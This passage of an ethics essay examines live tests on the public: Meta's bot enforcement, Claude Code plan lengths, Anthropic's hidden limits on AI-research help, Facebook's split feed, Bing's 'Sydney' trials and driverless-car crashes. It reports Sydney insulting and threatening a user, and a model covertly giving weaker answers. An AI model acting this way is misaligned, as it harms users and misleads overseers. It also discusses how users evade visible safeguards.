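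To limit wrongful enforcement, Meta included only accounts flagged by bot-detection classifiers with more than 90% precision, meaning that more than nine in ten flagged accounts were automated. Only about 12% of the people ChatGPT's router switched in the middle example would show signs of suicidal planning. Meta needed a higher standard because losing an account is much worse than getting a cautious answer.

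Even at 90% precision, as many as 200,000 of the accounts could have belonged to innocent people. But these people were already subject to Meta's old rules, which on Instagram typically disabled a suspicious account or did nothing. Some innocent users may have been better off in the experiment, because the new software could ask them to solve a puzzle instead of disabling their accounts. This fits Michelle Meyer's defence of A/B tests well, since Meta could reasonably have given either system to everyone.

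A bug in the wider system left some users unable to complete an identity check that asked them to upload photos of their face. The software stopped choosing that check two days after the bug was noticed. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that some innocent "power users" behave so much like bots that the software may treat them too harshly. There are too few of them to affect Meta's overall figures much, so optimizing only those figures would do little to correct this.

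The researchers gave several reasons for not asking for consent. They could not predict which accounts the classifiers would flag, and asking everyone would have taken a lot of engineering work. People who knew about the study might also have behaved differently, and those who agreed to take part might not have been typical users.

The last two reasons are the strongest, because someone who runs a scraping bot could refuse to take part or change tactics. The others are less convincing, since Meta could have asked for general consent when people signed up. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their assumptions about how consent would affect such a study.

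They relied instead on "proxy consent", in which an institution agrees on behalf of its members, as a university might for a study of its computer network. Here the institution was Meta, which was running the experiment and stood to gain from it. Its reviewers also pointed to the terms of service, which have the same weaknesses as a form of consent that they had in Facebook's mood experiment.

### Shorter plans in Claude Code

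A product test can weaken people's control over AI even when nobody is testing a safeguard. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a mode in which it writes a plan before changing code, so the user can correct the plan or stop the work.

In March 2026 a developer who posts as ramoz complained about being put in an undisclosed test of this feature. The Anthropic engineer responsible replied on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The engineer had hoped that shorter plans would make people reach their usage limits less often, with similar results. A few thousand users, including ramoz, got the strictest version, which limited plans to 40 lines. Early results showed little effect on usage limits, so the engineer ended the test.

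The engineer wrote that plans keep the AI on track and help users "gain confidence in what the model is about to do". A shorter plan may be easier to read, but it may leave out the detail that would have alerted the user to a mistake. You can't tell from usage limits whether that happened. Anthropic could have checked by giving paid testers long and short plans containing deliberate mistakes and counting how many they caught in each kind.

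Other programmers disagreed about whether the test was acceptable. One asked whether the critics would rather have Anthropic change the feature for everyone without testing it. Another pointed out that a business can't properly evaluate Claude Code if some of its staff may be using a deliberately different version. He or she added that an undisclosed test would be far worse if an employer were using the AI to choose whom to hire.

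Anthropic had little reason to keep this test secret. Users had no reason to evade a shorter plan, and knowing about the test would hardly have changed how quickly they reached their usage limits. A one-line notice with an opt-out would have let people who depended on detailed plans keep them.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that it deliberately hid from users. The model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, said that Claude would give less effective help with building the most advanced language models. The original passage, quoted by Willison (2026), said these limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic soon replaced the passage, but the revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the first version of the safeguard "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

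Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous AI without adequate safeguards. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). But many researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Critics feared the limits would interfere with academic work and make it impossible to measure the model's abilities properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

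A hidden limit can do more harm than a refusal, because a user Claude refuses can try another tool, while one who gets a deliberately weak answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. Anyone doing similar research also has reason to doubt the answers they get, even if they are outside the 0.03%.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said it would make the safeguard visible. Its apps now send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation: people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. The company called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong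 tradeoff".

Openness did have a drawback. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the safeguard. Fable 5's filters were already very sensitive. Understanding AI found that the day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic says in the system card that it prioritized broad coverage so that it could launch sooner, and would make the filters more precise afterwards. Early users therefore experienced false alarms that longer testing might have removed.

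### When to tell users about a safeguard

Anthropic was right that notifying users can help them evade a safeguard. If a system tells users every time it blocks a request, they can keep rewording the request until the notices stop. Meta saw something similar when it began showing a warning to suspected scrapers on Instagram. At first its software selected the warning 13% of the time, but a month later some scrapers had learned to get round it and the figure had fallen to 4%. Scraping still fell by 24% over that period, so a safeguard can remain useful after some people have learned to evade it.

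A company can keep secret exactly what triggers a safeguard while still telling people that the safeguard exists and when it has taken effect. Anthropic did this from the start for requests about biology and cybersecurity, where evading the safeguard could be disastrous, so it is hard to see why Anthropic needed more secrecy for AI research.

The case for secrecy is even weaker for ChatGPT's router, because most people in distress are not trying to defeat it. Some might hide their feelings to keep talking to a familiar model, which is a real danger, but OpenAI had already accepted that risk by having ChatGPT name the active model when asked. By November 2025, some switched answers were even labeled with the model that wrote them, so OpenAI evidently did not think labels would ruin the safeguard.

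A notice saying "you seem to be in distress" would be wrong for most of the people who saw it in the example above, and might upset the rest. A neutral label saying that a different model wrote the answer avoids this problem, and a button next to it could let users report a mistake.

Such a label would probably have brought OpenAI more complaints at first. But the company needed to hear about false alarms to reduce them, and users can't report a switch they haven't noticed. Users soon complained anyway, and many objected to the secrecy as well as the switch.

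## Tests run first in a few countries

ChatGPT's safety router selected people by what they wrote, but companies also select people by where they live, trying a change in a few countries before releasing it more widely. The company decides which countries take the risk for all the others. Facebook tested a change to its news feed this way in 2017, and Microsoft did the same with the chatbot that became Bing Chat.

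### Facebook's split feed

In October 2017 Facebook divided the news feed in two for users in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. Friends' posts and advertisements stayed in the main feed. Facebook moved posts from the pages of newspapers, brands, celebrities and politicians to a separate feed called Explore, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Facebook ends with testing the criticised feature* (2018). Nieman Lab pointed out that publishers could return to the main feed by buying ads.

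Facebook said it was testing whether people would like separate places for personal and public posts. Some publishers elsewhere feared the test would reach them next, but Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote that Facebook had "no plans to roll this test out further", The Tribune reported. The company ended the test on 1 March 2018, more than four months after it began (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*).

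Publishers lost much of their audience almost at once. Filip Struhárik, a journalist at the Slovak newspaper Denník N, reported that several pages were reaching about two-thirds fewer people within two days. The 60 largest Slovak media pages got about a quarter as many likes, comments and shares as before. Dina Fernández of the Guatemalan news site Soy502 said it had lost 66% of its traffic overnight. These were early figures from the publishers' side, but such a sudden drop is hard to explain without the test. Smaller outlets that had built their audiences on Facebook also lost traffic quickly, according to VnExpress' *Facebook ends test that split News Feed in two in six countries*.

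The test hurt readers too. Facebook made the change without warning, and some users said few people understood what had happened to their feed, The Next Web (2018) reported. In Serbia, Šajkaš feared that the test would cut independent journalists and civil society groups off from the public. In Tobitt's *Facebook ends experiment to take news out of users' News Feed*, a Cambodian freelancer accused Facebook of playing a "dangerous game". The Cambodia Daily, one of the country's few independent newspapers, had closed a month before the test after the government gave it a huge tax bill.

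In *Did Facebook's "Explore" experiment increase our exposure to fake news?*, the Sri Lankan commentator Gunawardene (2018) raised another possible harm. A rumour that a friend shared would stay in the main feed, while a newspaper's correction would go to Explore unless the newspaper paid or another friend shared it.

Facebook's findings were modest. *Ending the Explore Feed Test* (Mosseri, 2018) reports that people surveyed were less satisfied with the posts they saw, and that the second feed did not help them connect with friends and family. The Next Web suggested that the clumsy introduction might partly explain this result, since people who don't know that a second feed exists can hardly judge it fairly. Facebook acknowledged that it had made important information harder to reach and had not communicated the test clearly.

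### Bing Chat's early trials

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using technology from OpenAI. Within two weeks more than a million people in 169 countries had access to it. Some had alarming conversations with it. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy.

Users in India were already talking to Sydney eleven weeks before the launch. On 23 November 2022, one of them complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude after she compared it to a robot. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), when she warned that she might report it, it replied that nobody would believe her and called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. *Early testers reported problems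 with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the company's support representative did not seem to know what the users were talking about and asked whether the post concerned Bing.

The complaint attracted little attention until February, when Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic found it and posted about it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes how the complaint then spread. Schmidt believed Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia.

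Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company began testing in India in late 2020, and said the lessons had informed the new Bing. Public tests inside Bing began in a few countries in 2021, according to a report in The Verge summarised by MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023). Microsoft did not comment when Mollman asked about the November exchange. He could not verify it independently, though the replies closely resembled those that Roose and others received.

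Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, said Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

A dispute over the trials' safety review became public in June 2024. By Microsoft's account, it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review the most advanced models before their first release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees thought it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, according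 to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. The company soon withdrew its denial and confirmed that it had tested an early version without the board's approval, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

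Microsoft defended testing on the public. "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," said its vice president Yusuf Mehdi, quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The center would have preferred that companies keep such products in the lab until they were safe. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like the ones in his conversation would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

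Scott may have been right about the lab, but users in India had apparently discovered the problem already. Microsoft eventually limited the number of exchanges in a conversation because long sessions could confuse the model. It could have tried that before the launch if someone had read the forum and followed up.

### Why these countries?

Mosseri explained why Facebook ran its test and promised to change how the company decided where to test, but he did not explain why it chose those six countries. Microsoft has not explained its choice either, so any account of the companies' motives is partly guesswork.

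Facebook probably chose its six countries partly because they were small. The largest, Sri Lanka, had about 21 million people. Most of the six also have their own languages and fairly self-contained media, which makes it easier to see the effects of changing a whole market at once. Bolivia and Guatemala fit this explanation less well because they share Spanish with much larger countries.

India is a large, well-connected country with many English speakers, whose conversations would be useful for a later launch in the United States. Microsoft has also long had search engineers in Hyderabad. These are sound reasons to test there and to expect good support for users who report a problem.

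It would be more troubling if companies chose these countries because scrutiny there is weak, but the evidence for that is mixed. Independent journalists in Cambodia and Serbia were under pressure, and the split feed hurt the people who would normally report on such a test. But Slovakia is in the European Union and has a free press, and Struhárik publicised the damage within days. India has a large press, though it did not pick up the complaint about Sydney for three months.

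A company's losses from a failed test are easier to measure. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's revenue per user was $26.76 in the United States and Canada, but only $2.54 in Asia and the Pacific and $1.86 in the region that included Latin America. At those rates, losing a user in Guatemala would have cost Facebook about a fourteenth as much as losing one in the United States. Microsoft had little to lose in India, where hardly anyone used Bing. A company that wants to limit its losses will naturally start in places like these, but Facebook's low revenue in Guatemala does not reduce a newsroom's losses there.

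Neither group got much in return. Facebook users in the rest of the world avoided an unpopular feature, while those in the six countries only got their old feed back. Publishers in those countries did not regain their previous exposure, because Facebook had meanwhile reduced the amount of news in everyone's feed. Indian users could in principle benefit from a better chatbot later, like everyone else, but the warning that one of them gave Microsoft protected nobody.

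### Who should go first?

The Belmont Report does not forbid testing in poorer or smaller countries, but it says researchers should choose subjects for "reasons directly related to the problem being studied", rather than because they are easy to reach. It also says researchers should avoid relying heavily on groups unlikely to benefit from the results.

Facebook does badly by this standard because it wanted to know whether people liked having two feeds, which it could have asked in Canada. Microsoft's choice is easier to defend if it planned to offer the chatbot in India and wanted to see how Indians used it. If it only wanted English conversations from people whose complaints would do it little damage, it chose them for its own convenience.

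The philosopher Hans Jonas went further in a 1969 essay on medical experiments, arguing that researchers should look for subjects first among themselves, since they understand the work best and care most about its success. Other people should come next if they understand the experiment well, are strongly committed to its purpose and are really free to refuse. People with little knowledge or freedom should come last. Jonas knew that this reversed the usual practice, because such people are easier to find than the ones he wanted first.

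By Jonas's rule, Microsoft should have started with its own staff, then invited programmers and technology journalists who knew how chatbots can go wrong. Roose was a good candidate. The conversation unsettled him, but he understood what he was talking to, and his complaint reached the front page of The New York Times while the one from India stayed on a forum. Well-informed testers may be less easily hurt, and companies are more likely to listen to them.

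Facebook could likewise have begun with its employees and with large publishers that agreed to take part. But testing on employees would not have shown how Cambodian readers find news, and a rich American newspaper would not have suffered like a small Serbian one. Jonas's rule protects vulnerable people at first, but a company that tests only on its staff and then releases the product to everyone will discover the harm to vulnerable people only after the release. The rule works better for deciding the order in which to add groups to a test than for choosing a permanent set of testers.

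A lottery is another way to choose. When everyone has an equal claim to avoid a burden, drawing lots gives each person the same chance of bearing it. Some countries have chosen conscripts this way. Random choice also prevents a company from quietly picking the people whose complaints matter least to it.

Drawing six countries by lot would have been fairer than choosing six convenient ones, but some country's publishers would still have lost most of their Facebook audience. Facebook could have avoided this by drawing individual users instead. Suppose the six countries had 30 million users, or 1.5% of the 2 billion Facebook had worldwide. If it had drawn 30 million people at random from all countries, and publishers had lost two-thirds of their reach among those people, then

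average loss of reach per publisher = 1.5% × 2/3 = 1%

The same number of users would have had a split feed, but few newsrooms would have noticed. Facebook would have learned less about how publishers respond when the feed changes for a whole country, but that was not the test's stated purpose.

If Microsoft had chosen Bing's test users at random, the unpleasant conversations would have been spread among countries, including some where journalists or regulators might have reacted sooner. But people chosen at random have not necessarily agreed to take part, and they could have included a lonely teenager who had never heard of language models. Choosing at random from informed volunteers would avoid that problem.

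### Judging risk before or after the event

In the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, by contrast, an action is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. You test this by comparing individuals' objections one at a time, so a thousand people who each want a slightly better news feed can't combine their wishes to outweigh one editor who would lose a job.

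Risk makes this comparison difficult, because people can object at two different times. Before a test, each user can complain only about a small chance of harm. If *p* is the chance of an injury and *H* is how bad it would be, the objection is roughly

objection before the event = p × H

Anyone injured in the test suffers the whole of *H*. With enough users, the company can be almost certain beforehand that someone will be injured, even though it can't tell who.

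In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues for judging a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Although about a thousand children would die with the second vaccine, Frick thinks we should choose it, because it gives every child the better prospect, and a parent thinking only of their own child could reasonably want it. If that choice is right for one child, he sees no reason why it would be wrong for a million.

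Frick was arguing against Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who had argued in 2013 that we should decide as we would if we had full information. In the vaccine example, if we knew which thousand children would die, we could hardly tell them that they must die to spare the others a limp. We already know that about a thousand will die, so on this view, not knowing which ones is a poor reason to discount their deaths.

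Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view has some force as an objection to Frick, but it would rule out too much if we applied it to everything. Air travel will sooner or later kill someone on the ground who never flies, and each passenger's convenience is trivial compared with that person's life. Yet few people conclude that we should ban aircraft. Judging risk before the event explains why ordinary activities like this are acceptable, provided people take reasonable precautions.

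Frick argues that each stage of a plan must be justifiable to the people it affects at that stage, so a fair chance beforehand does not excuse whatever follows. If a government picked a few people by lot for deadly medical experiments that would improve everyone's health, each citizen might have better prospects with the lottery than without it. But after the draw, the government would have to force particular people to die for the benefit of others, and Frick argues that it could not justify this to them.

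That condition matters for live tests because companies learn who is suffering while the test is still running. Under it, Facebook's test was fairly clearly wrong. Facebook could predict that moving publishers out of the main feed would lose them readers, so the editors in the six countries faced a near-certain loss from the start. Struhárik published figures within days, but Facebook continued the test for another four months. It could not tell those editors that they had faced the same small risk as everyone else, because it had chosen to run the test only in their countries.

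Bing's trials are easier to justify when judged beforehand, because each Indian user had a small chance of an abusive conversation and some chance of getting useful answers. When the trials are judged afterwards, one user's distress still counts in full, but an insult from a chatbot is a fairly small harm for most people. Microsoft failed after a user reported the problem. It owed her an answer and owed later users a warning or a repair, however one judges the original risk.

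### Ten million users or ten thousand volunteers

Suppose a company wants to try a new chatbot feature that may occasionally cause a serious mental health crisis. It can give the feature to ten million ordinary users for about a minute each, or ask ten thousand volunteers to use it for more than two hours a day for a week. If the risk rises in proportion to use, a user might face a risk of one in a million and a volunteer a risk of one in a thousand. The expected number of injuries is the same:

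10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10

The chance that nobody is hurt is also nearly the same under both plans, about one in 22,000. Someone who cares only about the number of injuries has no reason to prefer either plan, but the theories of fair selection lead to different conclusions about which to choose.

| Theory | Better plan | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Belmont's selection rule | Volunteers | They have agreed, though the company must not recruit them because they are poor or easy to reach |
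| Jonas's order | Volunteers | They can include staff and others who understand the test and support its purpose |
| Lottery | Ten million users | The risk is shared equally, without singling anyone out |
| Contractualism, judged before the event | Ten million users | Nobody faces more than a one-in-a-million risk, although a volunteer's free consent weakens the objection to a higher one |
| Contractualism, judged after the event | Volunteers, by a small margin | About ten people suffer equally badly either way, but the injured volunteers had accepted the risk |

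The company could also draw ten thousand people by lot from its ten million users and give them the volunteers' heavier exposure. Before the draw, each user's chance of injury would be

10,000/10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

That is the same as if everyone had used the feature briefly. A supporter of lotteries could accept either plan. Under Frick's condition, though, the company must also justify the test to the ten thousand after the draw, when each faces a risk of one in a thousand. It would then need their consent, and those who refused should be free to leave.

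Risk can also be spread very unequally among users, whatever the average. If a thousand of the ten million users are especially vulnerable and suffer all ten injuries, their risk is one in a hundred and everyone else's is zero. The case for exposing all ten million depends on the risk being equal, or on nobody being able to tell who is in greater danger. A company that could find out but chooses not to can't use its ignorance to justify the test. If it tests on volunteers, it can first ask about their mental health and exclude those most at risk.

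The volunteers also make the harm much easier to detect. Suppose that 50 people in every million would have a similar crisis that week anyway. Among ten million users, the company should expect about 500 ordinary crises, and chance would often move that number up or down by 20 or more, so it couldn't distinguish ten extra cases from normal variation. Among ten thousand volunteers, it should expect an average of 0.5 ordinary crises, so ten more would be obvious.

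The company could therefore use the volunteers in batches of a hundred and stop after the first batch in which someone was seriously hurt. On average, it would injure about one person instead of ten. It would also know who was hurt and could pay for their treatment.

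## Driverless cars on public roads

A company that tests a driverless car on public roads can't choose whom it puts at risk, unlike one that tests a chatbot on volunteers. Some governments therefore impose requirements that chatbot companies rarely face, such as a permit, proof of insurance and regular incident reports. Of the two best-known collisions, one happened in Arizona, which required almost nothing, and the other in California, which required all three.

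### Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and homeless, and was crossing outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

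The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | How it responded |
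|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, alternating | Expected it to stay still or to continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Expected the same |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly ahead | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
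| 0.2 | A bicycle directly ahead | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Much of this followed from Uber's earlier decisions. Its engineers had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded her previous locations, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

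Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, and not merely to make it less severe. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the emergency, and was travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed, then

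speed at impact = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

That is about 18 mph. The actual speed would have been somewhat higher because brakes take a moment to build up force, but most pedestrians survive a collision at around 20 mph.

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the car's speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the braking might have worked less well on the road.

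Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones in less than a year, so Uber had reason to know that its staff were getting distracted. The company had no dedicated safety manager.

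Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its operation in Tempe, which had employed 254 vehicle operators. Before resuming, it put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber could have learned most of these useful lessons on a closed track with a dummy and a bicycle.

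### Who took the blame

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) points out that prosecutors did not charge Uber.

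The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, despite having little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

Vasquez fits this description only in part. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. But it also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, 73 of them with Vasquez. If a company pays people to sit alone at night and watch a car drive itself around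 the same loop, some of them will look away. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for looking at her phone, but it is much harder to defend the fact that nobody faced charges over the missing colleague, the disconnected brakes or the one-second pause.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise already had permission to run a commercial service, so this was not legally a test, but the company was still learning how its cars behaved in unusual situations.

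Cruise said that the taxi could not have avoided the first impact, but it then dragged the woman because it tried to pull over. Cruise had programmed its cars to do this after some kinds of collision so that they wouldn't block traffic, and the taxi misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. Engineers hired by GM found that it had also failed to detect where she was and miscalculated its own position, according to Carrier Management (2024). A human driver who had just run someone over would almost certainly have stopped and got out to look.

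Cruise then made things worse for itself in its dealings with regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise's staff had tried to play regulators a video of the whole event. A poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The firm concluded that these dealings revealed "a fundamental misapprehension" of Cruise's obligations (quoted in OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024). Cruise paid for the report, but the findings are damaging enough to be credible. The law professor Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's.

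California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about 900 people. It reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency (NHTSA), and a criminal fine of $500,000. All three penalties were for misleading or incomplete reports about the collision, not for the dragging itself. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

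Nobody was in the driver's seat to blame this time, so the company bore the financial and criminal penalties, which is an improvement on what happened in Tempe. But a company that reported a similar collision promptly and honestly might have paid little beyond compensation, so most of the pressure to prevent such collisions has to come from the permit system and the fear of losing a permit.

### How California's permits work

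Arizona did not ask companies to apply for a permit when Uber was testing in Tempe. California already had a permit system, which it tightened in April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must test its cars under controlled conditions and then pass through three stages on public roads. The mileages below are for ordinary cars, and those for heavy trucks are ten times as high.

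| Stage | What the company needs first | Who is in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A written safety case, trained drivers with good records, and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages | A test driver |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, notice to local authorities, and staff who answer emergency calls within 30 seconds | Nobody in the driver's seat, and only passengers who ride free |
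| Commercial service | Another 50,000 miles, public notice, and a finding by the DMV that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" | Members of the public |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for the next stage. It has to cover how the company manages risk, responds to incidents and learns from them, all of which Uber did badly. The DMV may ask outside experts to check the safety case. However, the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out, so a good deal depends on officials' judgement.

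The $5 million can take the form of insurance, a bond or a certificate showing that the company can pay from its own funds. This protects victims if a small company injures someone and goes bankrupt, but an injured person still has to win a judgment or negotiate a settlement to be paid. The amount is also too low. The rules printed in Autoblog (2014) already required $5 million twelve years ago, and inflation has since reduced its value by about a quarter. The reported settlement in the Cruise case was more than $5 million for one person, who survived.

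During testing, companies must report collisions, miles driven, hard braking, cars that get stuck in traffic, and failures of the driving system. Until 2026 they instead had to report every "disengagement", meaning any time the car left autonomous mode. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped these reports because they did not offer meaningful insight into safety. Many disengagements were routine or precautionary, and a company could lower its count by telling drivers to intervene less, which would be a dangerous instruction to give a safety driver like Vasquez. But the companies, which had lobbied for the change, now have to decide which interventions followed a real failure.

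If something goes wrong, the DMV can suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can also limit the company's fleet, or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These milder measures matter because a regulator that can only impose a complete ban may hesitate to do so. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

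A company can avoid most of these rules by keeping a human in charge. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). Its customers there drive with software that steers and brakes for them, but because they have to supervise it constantly, it counts as driver assistance and not as an autonomous vehicle. Millar and Heppner observed in 2023 that Tesla labelled much of this software "beta" and that its drivers had received no formal training. These drivers, who pay for their cars, do the same job for which Vasquez received three weeks of instruction.

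### What testers owe a pedestrian

Jason Millar and Caitlin Heppner, of the University of Ottawa, think anyone whom a public test puts at risk is a test subject, including pedestrians and cyclists. They propose three principles from medical research for technologies that can seriously harm people:

- Informed consent: this should include a meaningful chance to opt out.
- Standard of care: a test should not take away proven protections that people would otherwise have.
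- Adverse event reporting: companies should report harm publicly, and should stop a test if the harm passes an agreed threshold.

Passengers and test drivers can consent to a driverless car test, but informed consent is close to impossible for pedestrians, who may not notice a test car until it is too late to avoid it. Herzberg could not have agreed to Uber's test, because nobody told her about it. Even if Uber had put up signs along the route, she could have opted out only by staying off the road.

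California requires companies to notify local authorities before driverless testing but does not let those authorities refuse, so a city cannot withhold consent on behalf of its residents. When San Francisco's officials objected to a large expansion of driverless taxis in 2023, the state approved it anyway, less than two months before the Cruise collision. A local veto would give residents some say, but it would also let rich suburbs push testing into poorer places, raising the same fairness problems as Facebook's choice of six small countries.

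The standard of care works much better for pedestrians. Millar and Heppner apply it to Volvo's emergency braking, the existing protection that Uber switched off. Their idea could be extended to the whole car and its operator, so that a test should not put people on the street in more danger than an ordinary car with a competent driver would. Pedestrians never consented to ordinary traffic either, but they know roughly what to expect from it. Learner drivers meet a similar standard by driving with an instructor and insurance. Uber's car did not meet it, because it had less emergency braking than the same Volvo in a showroom, and nobody was checking its driver.

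Adverse event reporting would probably not have saved Herzberg on its own. In the 18 months before her death, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. A regulator who counted collisions would have seen little cause for alarm. Reports of near misses, or of how often operators looked at their phones, would have been more useful.

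### The argument from lives lost to delay

Every safeguard takes time, and ordinary driving kills a great many people while developers work on an alternative. In the United States, 36,560 people died in road crashes in 2018. The NTSB told the Senate that most of these tragedies could be linked to human error and that automation could reduce them significantly. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them costs lives:

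lives lost per year of delay = road deaths per year × share of driving the new cars would do × reduction in deaths per mile

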